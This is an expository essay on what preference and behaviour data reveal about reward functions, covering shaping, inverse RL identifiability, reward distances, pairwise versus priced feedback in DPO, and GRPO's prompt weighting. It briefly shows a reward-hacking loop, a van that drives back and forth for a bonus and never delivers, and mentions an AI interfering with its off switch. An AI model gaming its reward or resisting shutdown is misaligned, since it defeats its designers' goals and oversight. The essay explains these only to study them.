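The first two rows differ because a finite history can stop in any state. If it stops after n steps, shaping changes its return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on the state where it stops. A person who can compare "drive out, and then nothing more" with "nothing" can distinguish the original reward of −5 from the shaped reward of 13. Full trajectories either reach a state where Φ is 0 or continue until discounting makes γⁿΦ(sₙ) negligible.

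Starting states explain the other condition in the second row. If some trajectories start at the depot and others on the road, a person who compares them reveals how good it is to start in each place. The van's behaviour doesn't reveal this because the van can't choose where it starts. This comparison is another of the impossible choices that economists disagree about, like Mr Smith's choice between his wife living and dying.

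Optimal behaviour gives the least information about the reward function. In its own environment, the van drives out and delivers whether the penalty for driving is 5 or 8, and it would do the same if the reward for a delivery were 1,000. So even the difference comparisons mostly can't be recovered from optimal behaviour.

Random mistakes make behaviour more informative if they become rarer as they become more costly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that earn a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. Such an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value with future bonuses included and λ sets the amount of randomness. If we know λ, the ratio of two probabilities tells us the difference between the two action values. It doesn't tell us how good the state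 is. Cao and colleagues proved that, for any policy of this kind and any choice of state values v(s), exactly one reward function produces both:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and E averages over the possible next states. We can also see the problem by counting. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one level for each state.

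When people compare trajectories, their error rate similarly reveals how far apart two trajectories are in value, if they are more likely to make a mistake when the values are close. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than perfect ones, which may reveal only the order of the trajectories in a given environment. Inferring the size of the difference depends heavily on knowing the exact form of the noise and on asking about the same pair many times.

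### What a change of environment reveals

Suppose snow makes 60% of vans break down as soon as they leave the depot, which ends the task without a delivery. Driving out is now worth −5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = −1.4 under the original rewards, so the van should close. If the developer has stored only the shaped reward of 13 for driving out, the calculation becomes 13 + 0.4 × 0.9 × (−10) = 9.4, and the van drives out.

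Proper potential shaping would have avoided this, because its reward depends on the next state. Driving out would score 13 if the van reached the road and −5 if it broke down, an average of 2.2. Adding the −3.6 expected from the road gives −1.4, as before. But someone who had watched the van only in good weather could not have known the −5 for a breakdown, because vans never broke down in good weather.

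Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem occurs more generally. Suppose the data depend on the rewards only through action values in the original environment. A reward function that fits the data perfectly can then give any expected reward to every action whose possible results have different probabilities in the new environment than in the original. The result requires a reward function that can depend on the next state, as in r(s, a, s′).

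Behaviour in a second environment can also reveal information about rewards that behaviour in the first did not. If p is the chance of a breakdown, the van should drive out as long as 0.9 × (1 − p) × 10 is more than 5, which means p is below about 44%. An observer who sees that an expert driver stops going out above this threshold can infer that driving costs half as much as a delivery is worth. In good weather, any cost below 9 would have produced the same behaviour.

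Cao and colleagues prove that two agents' policies can be enough to determine r(s, a) up to an added constant. The agents must share the same reward function, choose actions with the randomness described above, and face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors. Different discount factors help because potential shaping works only for the γ it was designed for. At γ = 0.9, the van's gain of 18 cancels its later loss of 20, but at γ = 0.5 that loss counts as only 10.

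Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this precision is also necessary. The developer must know the expert's reward function up to a constant to guarantee good behaviour under new transition probabilities and safety constraints. They also show that less is identifiable when the expert obeys a safety constraint. Under their assumptions, an expert who keeps accidents below a limit acts exactly like one who has no limit but receives a certain penalty for each accident. An observer who treats that penalty as part of the reward will predict the wrong behaviour once the roads or the limit change.

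### Comparing two reward functions

Since very different numbers can produce the same behaviour, subtracting one reward function from another says little about how much they disagree. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first puts both functions into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn from fixed distributions. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one, and adjusts by a constant. If we replace R with the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), all the terms cancel, so all potential-shaped versions of a reward function have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the standard forms of two reward functions and reports the distance √((1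 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for functions that differ only by shaping and a positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC needs no model of the environment, but its random draws combine any state with any action and any next state, so they include steps that can't happen, such as delivering a parcel and arriving at the depot. The rewards for those steps affect the distance, although they never affect behaviour.

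STARC, which Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a family of distances that take the environment's transition probabilities into account. Each member converts the two functions to a standard form, rescales them to the same size and measures the distance between the results. One such form uses a fixed reference policy π with state values V:

C(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Let the van's reference policy be to finish at once, by closing at the depot and delivering on the road.

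| Action | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Driving costs 1 instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive out | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Close | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn back | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The original and shaped rewards now match exactly. The third function also makes the van drive out and deliver, but its standard form differs because it gives a higher reward for driving out relative to the loss from turning back. After each column is rescaled to length 1, the third column's distance from the original is 0.29, out of a possible 2. The standard form removes the level of each state and keeps the comparisons between differences.

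Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the return a system could lose, in the worst case, by optimising one reward function when another is correct. These bounds are guaranteed only for the environment used to calculate the distance. If the designer stores one reward for each action, the distance between the original and shaped functions is 0 in good weather, but the two functions lead to opposite choices in the snow.

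These distances can also measure errors in a reward function inferred from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use them to study what happens when the observer has the wrong model of how preferences lead to actions. This is the normal situation with people, who often discount the future differently from the standard model and are more sensitive to risk. (The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead compares a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a person's.)

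### Rewarding a state for what it leads to

A designer might reason that the road is a good place for the van because from there it can earn 10 for a delivery. At the depot, that future delivery is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the designer adds 9 to the reward for driving out, raising it from −5 to 4. The designer leaves all the other rewards unchanged.

Driving out and delivering is now worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. But the van can drive out, turn back, and drive out again to collect another 4. Doing this forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.81), or about 21, so the van never delivers a parcel. The designer has confused reward with *value*, the expected return from a state onwards. The return already included the future delivery, and the bonus counts it again on every trip.

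Potential shaping can encourage driving out without this problem. With Φ = 10 on the road, the van gets the same bonus of 9 when it arrives but loses 10 when it leaves. Delivering then scores 0 and turning back scores −10, so a round trip no longer earns a net reward.

Human feedback can introduce the same confusion. An evaluator comparing two short clips may prefer the one in which the van drives out to the one in which it closes, because a delivery will probably follow. That is a sound judgement about value, but a learning method that assumes the evaluator is adding up the rewards within each clip will conclude that driving out has a higher reward than closing, when the true rewards are −5 for driving out and 0 for closing.

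Cao and colleagues note that a common approach to learning from demonstrations makes a related assumption, implicitly treating the demonstrator as caring only about immediate rewards. In their formula, this amounts to setting every v(s) to the same constant. The inferred reward for an action then measures, up to a constant, how the action's value compares with the overall value of its state. This reward function reproduces the demonstrator's policy in the original environment, because any choice of v does, but it can fail in a new environment, where the same action may lead to a different future.

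## Comparing improvements on different prompts in language model training

Language model training also adds up scores from many situations, each of which is a prompt. People or automatic checkers judge the model's responses, and training adjusts a single set of parameters to raise the total. An adjustment that corrects a wrong date in the answer to one prompt may make a letter written for another prompt clumsier, so training needs some relative weight for the two effects. Developers rarely choose that weight, which usually follows from how they collect feedback and which training algorithm they use.

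### Prompts as world states

The payoff table carries over directly. Each prompt x is a column, each model is a row, and r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that the mathematics is the same as in Anscombe and Aumann's theory. There, an act attaches a lottery over prizes to every state. A language model π attaches a probability π(y | x) to every response y for every prompt x. If a developer's preferences between models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, the developer ranks models by

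Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summing over all prompts x and responses y.

The scores are a state-dependent utility function, because the same response can be perfect for one prompt and useless for another.

Unlike the health assistant, a language model can identify its column from the prompt. If it had separate parameters for each prompt, it could learn the best response to every one, and comparisons between prompts would not matter. But all prompts share the same parameters, and developers usually keep the trained model close to the original, so training can reach only some rows of the table. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a run of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. They tracked the loss, a measure of error, on 100 validation examples. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples had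 a higher loss than at the start.

The formula includes probabilities for the responses but not for the prompts. Users will send all the prompts, some far more often than others, so r(x, y) has to reflect both how much a better response matters and how often the prompt comes up. As with p(s)u(a, s), only the product of the two affects the ranking. Developers have to judge the importance themselves, though they can measure the frequency from their logs.

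### What a pairwise comparison measures

Most human feedback consists of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The usual way to turn these into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It assumes that annotators prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

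Developers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most likely. If two responses to a prompt score 3 and 1, the formula predicts that annotators will pick the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Scores of 53 and 51 give the same 88%, so developers cannot use comparisons within one prompt to detect a constant added to all of that prompt's scores. A fitted reward model still gives each prompt's scores an overall level, but that level depends on how the network happens to generalise.

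Doubling the scores to 6 and 2, however, raises the predicted frequency from 88% to 98%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore does compare differences across prompts, based on how consistently annotators agree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states the assumptions: each response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases follows the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution on every prompt. If the biases are spread twice as widely for poems as for arithmetic, the fitted scores will make every improvement to a poem look half as large as it should.

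### Why rankings within prompts cannot select a model

Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is about data that record only which of two responses to a prompt is better. No algorithm that uses only such data can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof needs two models and two prompts. Model A gives the right date in a history answer but writes a cold condolence letter. Model B gets the date wrong but writes a warm letter. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt and disagree about how much it matters:

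| Improvement | Value to an encyclopedia publisher | Value to a greeting-card company |
|---|---|---|
| Right date instead of wrong date | 10 | 1 |
| Warm letter instead of cold letter | 1 | 10 |

The publisher should get model A and the card company model B. But both label the right date and the warm letter as the better responses, so their datasets are identical. Any algorithm will return the same model for both, so one of them will get the wrong model. More comparisons of the same kind would not help.

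The theorem concerns one developer's preferences, so the difficulty arises even without combining different people's views. With many people, it arises even within a single prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that identical pairwise data can come from populations whose welfare differs greatly. If 60 people slightly prefer one response and 40 strongly prefer the other, the votes are the same as if all 100 cared equally.

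It is also a worst-case result. If one available model is better on every prompt, rankings are enough to find it. Rankings are also enough when a system generates several responses to a prompt and sends the one with the highest score, because this never makes the response to one prompt worse to improve the response to another. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and they tested theirs by selecting the best of 500 responses. Their argument holds for that use but fails when the scores are used to train one set of parameters on all prompts, because changing the scores can change which model has the higher total even if each prompt's responses stay in the same order.

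Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness result identifies what the missing information is. Two score functions r and r′ rank all models in the same way if and only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a above zero.

Adding b(x) to the reward doesn't change how models rank, because it adds the same amount to every model's total. Conversely, suppose r and r′ rank all models alike. Both totals are linear in the response probabilities, so the total under r′ must equal a times the total under r, plus a constant. If we change the response to a single prompt and leave the rest of the model alone, r′ − a·r cannot change, so it depends only on the prompt. The factor a must be the same for every prompt. A developer who wants to choose between models therefore needs difference comparisons between prompts but no level comparisons, such as whether a good condolence letter is better than a correct date.

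### Obvious mistakes and important mistakes

The Bradley–Terry model can use annotators' error rates to infer how strongly they prefer one response to another, but these rates can misrepresent the size of an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum show this with two pairs of responses. The responses in one pair differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly every time in both pairs, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. The model can also miss an important improvement. If a wrong drug dose looks plausible and annotators choose at random between it and the correct dose, the model will assign no value to correcting it.

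Choice frequency measures how easy a difference is to see, which is often related to its importance but not the same. Preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from other prompts that look similar.

Whitfill and Slocum also offer statistical evidence. They asked people to put a value on each improvement and found that the values were more tightly clustered, with thinner tails, than a logistic distribution. This is weaker than their other arguments because the logistic distribution in Sun and colleagues' derivation describes how annotators' biases vary. The true differences between responses could have any distribution across pairs.

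### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators for a price. A labeller ranks two responses and then states the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. The reward model is fitted so that the difference between the two scores is as close as possible to the stated price w:

minimise Σ [r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]², summing over all the labelled pairs.

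If the prices are accurate and cover every prompt and response, maximising the resulting scores always selects the most preferred model. Cardinal DPO (CDPO), a version of DPO based on the same idea, trains the model directly on the prices.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, priced more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Pricing a pair took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. One labeller gave a price of 6.34 for replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper answer to a question about data structures. The price was 0.13 for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family".

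The first of three experiments comparing CDPO with DPO used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, because a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer overall. Labellers compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then said which model they preferred. CDPO favoured a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. This implies that labellers were indifferent in 12 cases, where both methods counted as right, and preferred CDPO's choice in 32 of the other 36. This is the most direct evidence that prices carry information that rankings lack. However, the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

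The second experiment replaced people with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. CDPO learned from the exact difference between two scores, while DPO learned only from which was higher. Both methods trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model. CDPO's mean score was 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with a large difference in score. Because the labels contained no errors and came from the same reward model used in the final test, the result shows how much perfect information about preference strength would help, but not how well human prices work.

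In the third experiment, the same model learned from the real prices.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with labellers on the better response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
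| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was no better at predicting preferences overall, but it did better on pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as expected from changing the weights on different prompts. The size of the improvement is less certain. The Arena-Hard result is a 55% relative increase, but neither model won more than 6% of the time, and the paper gives no error bars for this experiment. Results also varied widely with a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With a looser setting, CDPO agreed with labellers 65% of the time and DPO 50%, but with a tighter setting both agreed only 34% of the time. CDPO led on the price-weighted measure at all three settings. The two methods were almost level on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning.

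### What the prices assume

The labellers' payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. A uniform exaggeration would do no harm, since it would only change *a*. Exaggeration would be a problem if it varied with the prompt, for example if people overstated what they would pay for safety because it sounds responsible.

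The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that paying $50 is 50 times as great a sacrifice as paying $1. This is reasonable for small sums. But if a labeller has a budget of $100 and their utility is the logarithm of the money they have left, paying $1 reduces their utility by ln(100/99), or about 0.01. Paying $50 reduces it by ln 2, or about 0.69, which is about 69 times as much. Stated prices would then understate the most important improvements, which the method is supposed to find.

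Labellers also differ in how much they value money. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, reasoning that the uniqueness result allows any rescaling. But the result only allows multiplying the prices for all prompts by the same factor, and in the training data each pair had only one labeller. If one labeller saw mostly medical questions and another mostly trivia, the division would give both sets of prices the same spread and remove a real difference in importance. The division is harmless only if the labellers saw similar mixtures of prompts. Some labellers also priced improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, rather than in money.

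Several labellers saw the same small test set and agreed about 67% of the time. The prices also may not represent the developer's preferences, which the theory is about, because they come from labellers who are reading a stranger's question and will not suffer if the medical advice is wrong.

Some researchers doubt that such answers reflect settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no real preference about complex or value-laden questions, and suggests judging how much a person's answers reveal by how consistent they are. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions they had written for an AI, and participants often picked the less accurate method. The experiment tested written instructions rather than prices, so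 it supports caution about stated preferences in general.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual responses. The average match was close to zero when the study measured those qualities with features of the text, but positive when it used other participants' impressions of them. An apparent gap between what people say they value and what they reward can therefore come from measuring the stated qualities badly.

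Easier questions can also reveal how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) improved its reward model with labels that recorded whether a preference was slight or clear. Response times did not help, although people might be expected to answer faster when their preference is clear. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits graded answers by learning thresholds on the difference between two scores, and predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. Using the same thresholds for every prompt would assume that "much better" means the same size of improvement for a condolence letter as for a drug dose. *Comparing Comparisons* asks people which of two pairs is easier to compare and treats the easier one as the stronger preference. That question is simple to answer, but the easiest difference to see, such as a spelling mistake, may not be the most important.

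### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators could also compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators often misjudge which is better. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, or 77.8% if the typical difference between responses doubles. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about how scores are distributed, pairs drawn from different prompts differ more on average and so receive more accurate labels.

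The experiments used six language models and two datasets, with 40,000 comparisons in the main runs. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons selected better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality and mostly disappeared when they were very different.

The annotators in these experiments were reward models, which score every response to every prompt on a single scale, so they can compare a sonnet with medical advice as easily as two sonnets. A person asked whether the sonnet or the medical advice is better might not know what the question means. If it asks which response is better *for its prompt*, a perfect sonnet ties with perfect medical advice, and all prompts end up with roughly the same scale. If it asks which outcome the person would rather bring about, the medical advice probably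 wins. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that cross-prompt annotation assumes that rewards are comparable across prompts. This assumption is plausible for two wordings of the same question, but less so if small changes in a prompt can change the reward sharply.

These are also level comparisons, which a developer does not need, according to the uniqueness result. Part of the larger difference between cross-prompt pairs comes from the b(x) terms, and learning those terms accurately does not improve the choice of model. Level comparisons can still settle some difference comparisons indirectly. Suppose a person ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as a safe dose, a warm letter, a cold letter and a dangerous dose. The gap between the two letters lies inside the gap between the two doses, so improving the dose must be worth more than improving the letter. If the order were a warm letter,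 a safe dose, a cold letter and a dangerous dose, the gaps would only overlap, and the ranking would not show which was larger.

Levels matter when a developer wants to reject every response that scores below a fixed threshold, whatever the prompt. *WildReward* (2026) tests whether a reward model's scores can be used this way. It takes responses that real users reacted to positively or negatively, mixes all the prompts together, and measures how often a liked response scores higher than a disliked one. It notes that existing benchmarks mostly test rankings within pairs, so a model could do well on them with arbitrary levels. *WildReward* trains its own model on graded user feedback with one scale for all prompts, and credits this with making scores more consistent across prompts. Because the test checks only levels, a reward model could pass it and still assign the wrong relative values to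 improvements on different prompts.

### How GRPO weights prompts

For maths and programming, an automatic checker can replace human judgement and award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every prompt then appears to have the same scale, but the training algorithm can change it. A widely used algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, often eight. GRPO calculates an *advantage* for each one,

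A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the response's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Subtracting μ is a state shift, which doesn't affect how prompts compare. Dividing by σ is a state scale. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its effect, building on earlier results. For a large group, the argument has three steps:

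1. Let p be the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly. Without the division, the average update from the prompt is ∇p, the change in parameters that raises p fastest. Every prompt has a weight of 1, and training raises the sum of all the success rates.
2. The variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), so σ = √(p(1 − p)).
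3. Dividing by σ turns the average update into ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). A small gain in p on this prompt therefore has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025 whose name stands for "GRPO Done Right", leaves out the division and keeps the flat weight. (It also changes how the algorithm treats long responses.)

| Success rate p | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Dr. GRPO | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
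|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 1 | 66% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1 | 43% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1 | 43% |
| 95% | 4.6 | 1 | 66% |

GRPO raises the sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over the prompts, because the derivative of this function is the weight above. Suppose an update would raise one prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% and lower another's from 50% to 42%. The update would lower Dr. GRPO's objective, the sum of the success rates, by 3 percentage points. With the same checker rewards, it would raise GRPO's objective, because the first change adds 0.19 and the second subtracts 0.16.

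The last column of the table shows why small groups soften the effect. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight produces 54% of the large-group update for a prompt solved 5% of the time and 93% for one solved half the time. This lowers the ratio between the two weights from 2.3 to about 1.3. They also estimate the effect of dividing by σ on a collection of 215,608 maths problems, using solve rates from an 8-billion-parameter model. With large groups, the share of the total update due to very easy and very hard problems rises from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simplified simulation with groups of eight, it rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

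*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training gives correct answers to hard prompts too little weight. This is compatible with the finding that GRPO gives hard prompts extra weight, because the two findings use different standards. The paper compares a group's estimate of the advantage with the true advantage on the same prompt, while GRPO's extra weight is relative to the plain sum of success rates. The paper considers only groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. If the model succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time, such a group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 12.5%. Before dividing by σ, a correct answer's advantage is then at most 0.875 instead of the true 0.95, and the division doesn't remove this bias.

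GRPO's weights depend on how often the model currently succeeds, which may be unrelated to how much success matters. A chess puzzle and a question about an overdose have the same weight if the model gets each right 5% of the time. If it improves to 50% on both, their weights fall by more than half. A prompt that the model always gets wrong has no influence, however serious the consequences.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase priorities that a developer has deliberately set. Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that the advantages stay the same if every reward r in a group changes to ar + b, with a positive. Suppose a developer makes a correct answer to a medical prompt worth 20 instead of 1. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 8.66, so a correct answer has an advantage of 15/8.66, or 1.73. With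 a reward of 1, the advantage is 0.75/0.433, which is also 1.73, so the 20-to-1 ratio has no effect. To preserve it, the developer could use Dr. GRPO or multiply the medical prompt's advantages by 20 after the division.

The same property helps when the checker makes random errors. If the checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the expected reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.9, and the expected reward for a wrong one rises from 0 to 0.1. This change has the form ar + b, so dividing by σ cancels its average effect. In Hou's two runs with such a checker, the model improved 91% and 106% as much as it had with a perfect one.

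### Does the division help?

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by σ as a way to choose step sizes. They prove, in a simplified model, that a prompt's reward variance limits how sharply the direction of improvement can change as the parameters move. Training can therefore safely take larger steps where the variance is low, and dividing by σ produces them. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, the version that divided by σ was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones at the 300th iteration, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, dividing by σ also helped on a harder training set, though this was only a single run. It made no clear difference across three runs on problems the model could mostly solve already.

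In Hou's replication with a 1-billion-parameter model, the scores with and without the division differed about as much as the scores from two runs of the same version. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, and standard GRPO scored 52.6%.

The clearest evidence against dividing by σ comes from tasks without an automatic checker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts from another benchmark. They attribute the gains to no longer amplifying noise. If eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by random errors of about 0.01, dividing by σ turns those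 errors into advantages of about 1, as large as those on a prompt where the responses differ in quality. Removing the division made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The division helps when rewards are reliable and prompts vary in difficulty, and hurts when rewards are noisy and close together. It makes little difference when rewards are reliable and the model already solves most of its problems. The experiments measured average accuracy or win rates, which count every test question equally, so none of them tested whether the resulting weights were right.

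### Faster learning and different priorities

Training stops before the model has solved every prompt, and because all prompts share the model's parameters, improving on some can limit improvement on others. The weights that GRPO and Dr. GRPO give to prompts therefore affect which mistakes remain. This makes them an implicit judgement about which mistakes are worse, even if the developer chose them to make training faster. If the model could eventually solve every prompt, both methods would have the same optimum, and the weights would affect only how quickly and in what order the model solved the prompts. Dividing by σ could then be judged by speed alone.

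Ge and colleagues describe a variant that separates the two. It picks each prompt with a probability proportional to σ and then divides the prompt's update by σ. The factors cancel on average:

σ · (∇p/σ) = ∇p

Each update still uses the theory's recommended step size, but prompts with larger steps come up less often, so every prompt has the same overall weight. On the largely solved training set, this variant did better than training without the division, especially early on. A developer could then multiply each prompt's update by a factor chosen for its importance, such as 20 for medical questions, and the average update would be weighted by those factors at any success rate between 0 and 1.

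## Comparisons that are missing or left out on purpose

A developer can give medical questions 20 times the weight of other questions only after deciding that 20 is the right number. People haven't made most decisions of this kind, because they usually rank outcomes only within the situation they have in mind. A utility function still needs a number for every outcome, so any method for filling the gaps also determines how different situations compare. Sometimes a designer leaves a comparison out on purpose. For example, an AI system that doesn't rank being switched off against continuing to run has less reason to interfere with its off switch.

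### Building a utility function from fragments

Stuart Armstrong has proposed building a person's utility function from *partial preferences*. These are judgements that compare situations in one respect and hold everything else fixed, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor." Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong looks for them in people's mental models because behaviour alone isn't enough to work out what someone wants.

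People have only a few partial preferences in mind at any time, so someone has to ask about the rest. But a long series of questions can create new preferences. Armstrong therefore relies on *one-step hypotheticals*, which are short questions that don't put the person in an unusual frame of mind. He gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because familiar concepts may not apply there.

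The next step is to turn the answers into numbers. In an early version, which he later replaced, Armstrong arranged the worlds that a person had ranked into separate chains, with no comparisons between chains. If a chain has n + 1 worlds, numbered from 0 at the bottom to n at the top, then

U(world k) = 2k − n.

Neighbouring worlds are 2 apart, and every chain averages zero.

One commenter imagined a person with two partial preferences. When everyone has food, water and shelter, more social connection is better. In extreme poverty, it is better to live in a country with a good safety net. If each chain has three worlds, the scores are:

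| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needs met, ranked by social connection | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Extreme poverty, ranked by safety net | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Centring both chains on zero gives the best of the poor worlds a higher score than an averagely sociable world where nobody goes hungry. The person never made this level comparison.

Armstrong replied that the person should add a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having basic needs met. This preference forms a chain with two levels, which score −1 and 1. With equal weights, the comfortable worlds then score −1, 1 and 3, and the poor ones −3, −1 and 1, so the best poor world still scores higher than the loneliest comfortable one. Every comfortable world ranks above every poor one only if the third preference has a weight of more than 2. The reply therefore works only if someone notices the missing preference and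 judges how much worse extreme poverty is.

Another commenter took two chains, A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z. D scores 3 and Z scores 2. Now add two copies of X that differ from it by the position of a single atom and are very slightly worse. The second chain has five worlds instead of three, so Z rises to 4 and overtakes D, although nobody has changed their mind about either. (Equal weighting of states had the same weakness when a designer listed 21 harmless illnesses separately.)

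Armstrong answered that all the steps in one partial preference should be equally strong. The trivial ranking of the copies would then be a separate partial preference with a tiny weight, and Z would stay at about 2. He agreed that this postpones the problem until someone combines the preferences. The commenter also suggested spacing the worlds in a chain according to the strength of each step, and Armstrong liked the idea. But as stated, it makes the reversal worse, because the formula still fixes the chain's total length at twice the number of steps. With two steps negligible, the other two stretch to about 4 each, and Z ends up at about 5.6. To avoid this, the total length would have to depend on the strengths too.

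A later version gave every chain a total length of 1. Adding the two copies then halves the gap between X and Z from 1 to 0.5, so the difference comparisons still depend on how many worlds someone lists.

### Why adding the fragments fails

Armstrong found a further problem with his original method. Suppose a person prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. The method gave the better world in each pair ½ and the worse one −½, then added up each world's scores.

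| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the scores | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fitting the gaps | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | −1 | −1 |

The person prefers A to B, but the two tie because B wins more comparisons against the other worlds. If the person also preferred B to a sixth world, B would overtake A. The method also counts some information twice. Preferring A to B and B to C already implies preferring A to C, but stating that last preference separately widens the gap between A and C from 1 to 2.

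His replacement looks for utilities whose gaps match the stated weights as closely as possible. With equal weights, it minimises

Σ [U(better) − U(worse) − 1]², summing over all the stated preferences.

The second row of the table shows the result, with B set to 0. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the gap of 2 implied by their comparisons with B and the gap of 1 stated directly.

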